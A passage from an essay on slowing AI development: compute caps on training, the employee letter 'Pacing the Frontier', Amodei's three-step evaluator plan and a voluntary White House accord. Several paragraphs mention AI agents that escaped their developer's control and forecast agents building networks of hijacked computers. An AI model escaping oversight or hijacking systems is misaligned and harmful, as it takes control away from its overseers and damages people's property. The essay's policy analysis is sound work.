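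Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, and regulators can estimate it before training begins. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's earlier deal with OpenAI used computing power to cap the size of the models Microsoft could train, and barred the company from pursuing AGI by itself. The deal shows that a company can work under a cap, but it is little evidence that rivals would accept one, because Microsoft got access to OpenAI's technology in return, and the cap disappeared after the two companies renegotiated.

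A cap on training computation has to limit the total as well as the rate, because limiting only the rate would slow a developer without stopping it. If a law allowed at most 10²⁷ calculations in training, a data centre that did 10²⁰ a second would reach the limit in about 116 days. One running at a tenth of that speed would reach it in a little over three years.

A fixed cap on the computing used for training becomes less effective as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after five years the same cap allows training that would have needed 32 times as much computing at the start. To hold ability steady, a government would have to halve the cap each year, and after ten years it would be about a thousandth of the original. A cap that low would restrict many ordinary businesses. The cap might have to last for decades, because scientists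 might need that long to satisfy the Statement's first condition.

Aguirre's best reply is that only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce the caps through those companies. That would slow most developers, including well-funded ones, but it would do less about chips already sold or a state that builds its own. Each government would also need to trust that its rivals were obeying. Enforcement therefore looks feasible for some years if the main chip-making countries agree, and increasingly doubtful after that. Supporters can fairly say that some years of delay are worth having, because a ban need not be permanent if researchers use the time to learn how to control superintelligence.

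### Pacing the frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, employees of the leading companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July 2026, including Amodei. By 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter, it had 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories knew the technology well, but they were a small minority of their companies' staff.

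Many reports made the letter sound stronger than it was. 6abc headlined its story *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the passage it quotes is about developing tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's statement about the letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, also placed the need "at some point in the future".

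Zuckerberg opposed slowing down, warning in his August essay that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead. He proposed giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair weaknesses in critical systems before the models' release. This would help with some dangers, but not with an agent that escapes during training. Aguirre replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should arrange a pause.

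In September Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. He worried that AI was starting to speed up the development of its successors, and he saw the escaped agents as a warning. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his forecast that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents of this kind could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

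Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with employee-like access. They would check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are the most practical part of the plan, because a company that can see its rivals keeping their promises has less reason to break its own.

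Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from misuse by customers, but it doesn't prevent the model from causing harm inside the company, and it leaves the company with abilities that nobody else has.

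In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the admission that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead. This is a good reason to have governments set the terms, but it doesn't show that the warning is false, since a company can benefit from a policy that is also right. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called humanity's passage to this power "inevitable" in January. Karpf and Aguirre both insist that nothing about it is inevitable.

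Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for that accusation by also supporting restrictions on the chips China could buy.

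On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The agreement is not legally binding. An auditor might make a company more careful, but none of these provisions limits how capable an AI system may become or how soon.

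Since then, the argument has moved towards legislation. On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, Gizmodo, October 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI laws and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. thezvi explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented five elements as a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

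### A slower pace or a different aim

Pacing AI development affects when superintelligence arrives. If it is six doublings of ability away, slowing from one doubling every four months to one a year would push its arrival from two years away to six. Researchers would gain four years, which could be extremely valuable, but the companies would still be building the same machine. Sutskever could sign the July letter without giving up his company's single goal, since a promise to keep safety ahead already implies slowing down when safety falls behind.

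Developers can also change their aim without slowing AI research overall. Aguirre wants powerful tools for medicine and science, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the Statement, wants developers to build such tools "rapidly". A company that moved its researchers from autonomous general systems to specialised medical ones might produce useful treatments sooner.

The two policies need different rules. Evaluators can tell whether a company finished its safety tests before moving on to a more capable model. If the aim of research changed, they would also need authority to stop a project for building the wrong kind of machine, even if it had passed every test. Amodei's three steps don't give them that authority.

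Mowshowitz's main objection to the second essay is that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei answers that the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful builders can make it very small. They disagree about whether care is enough for a machine that surpasses its makers. More time would help settle that only if the companies decided beforehand what evidence would make them stop.
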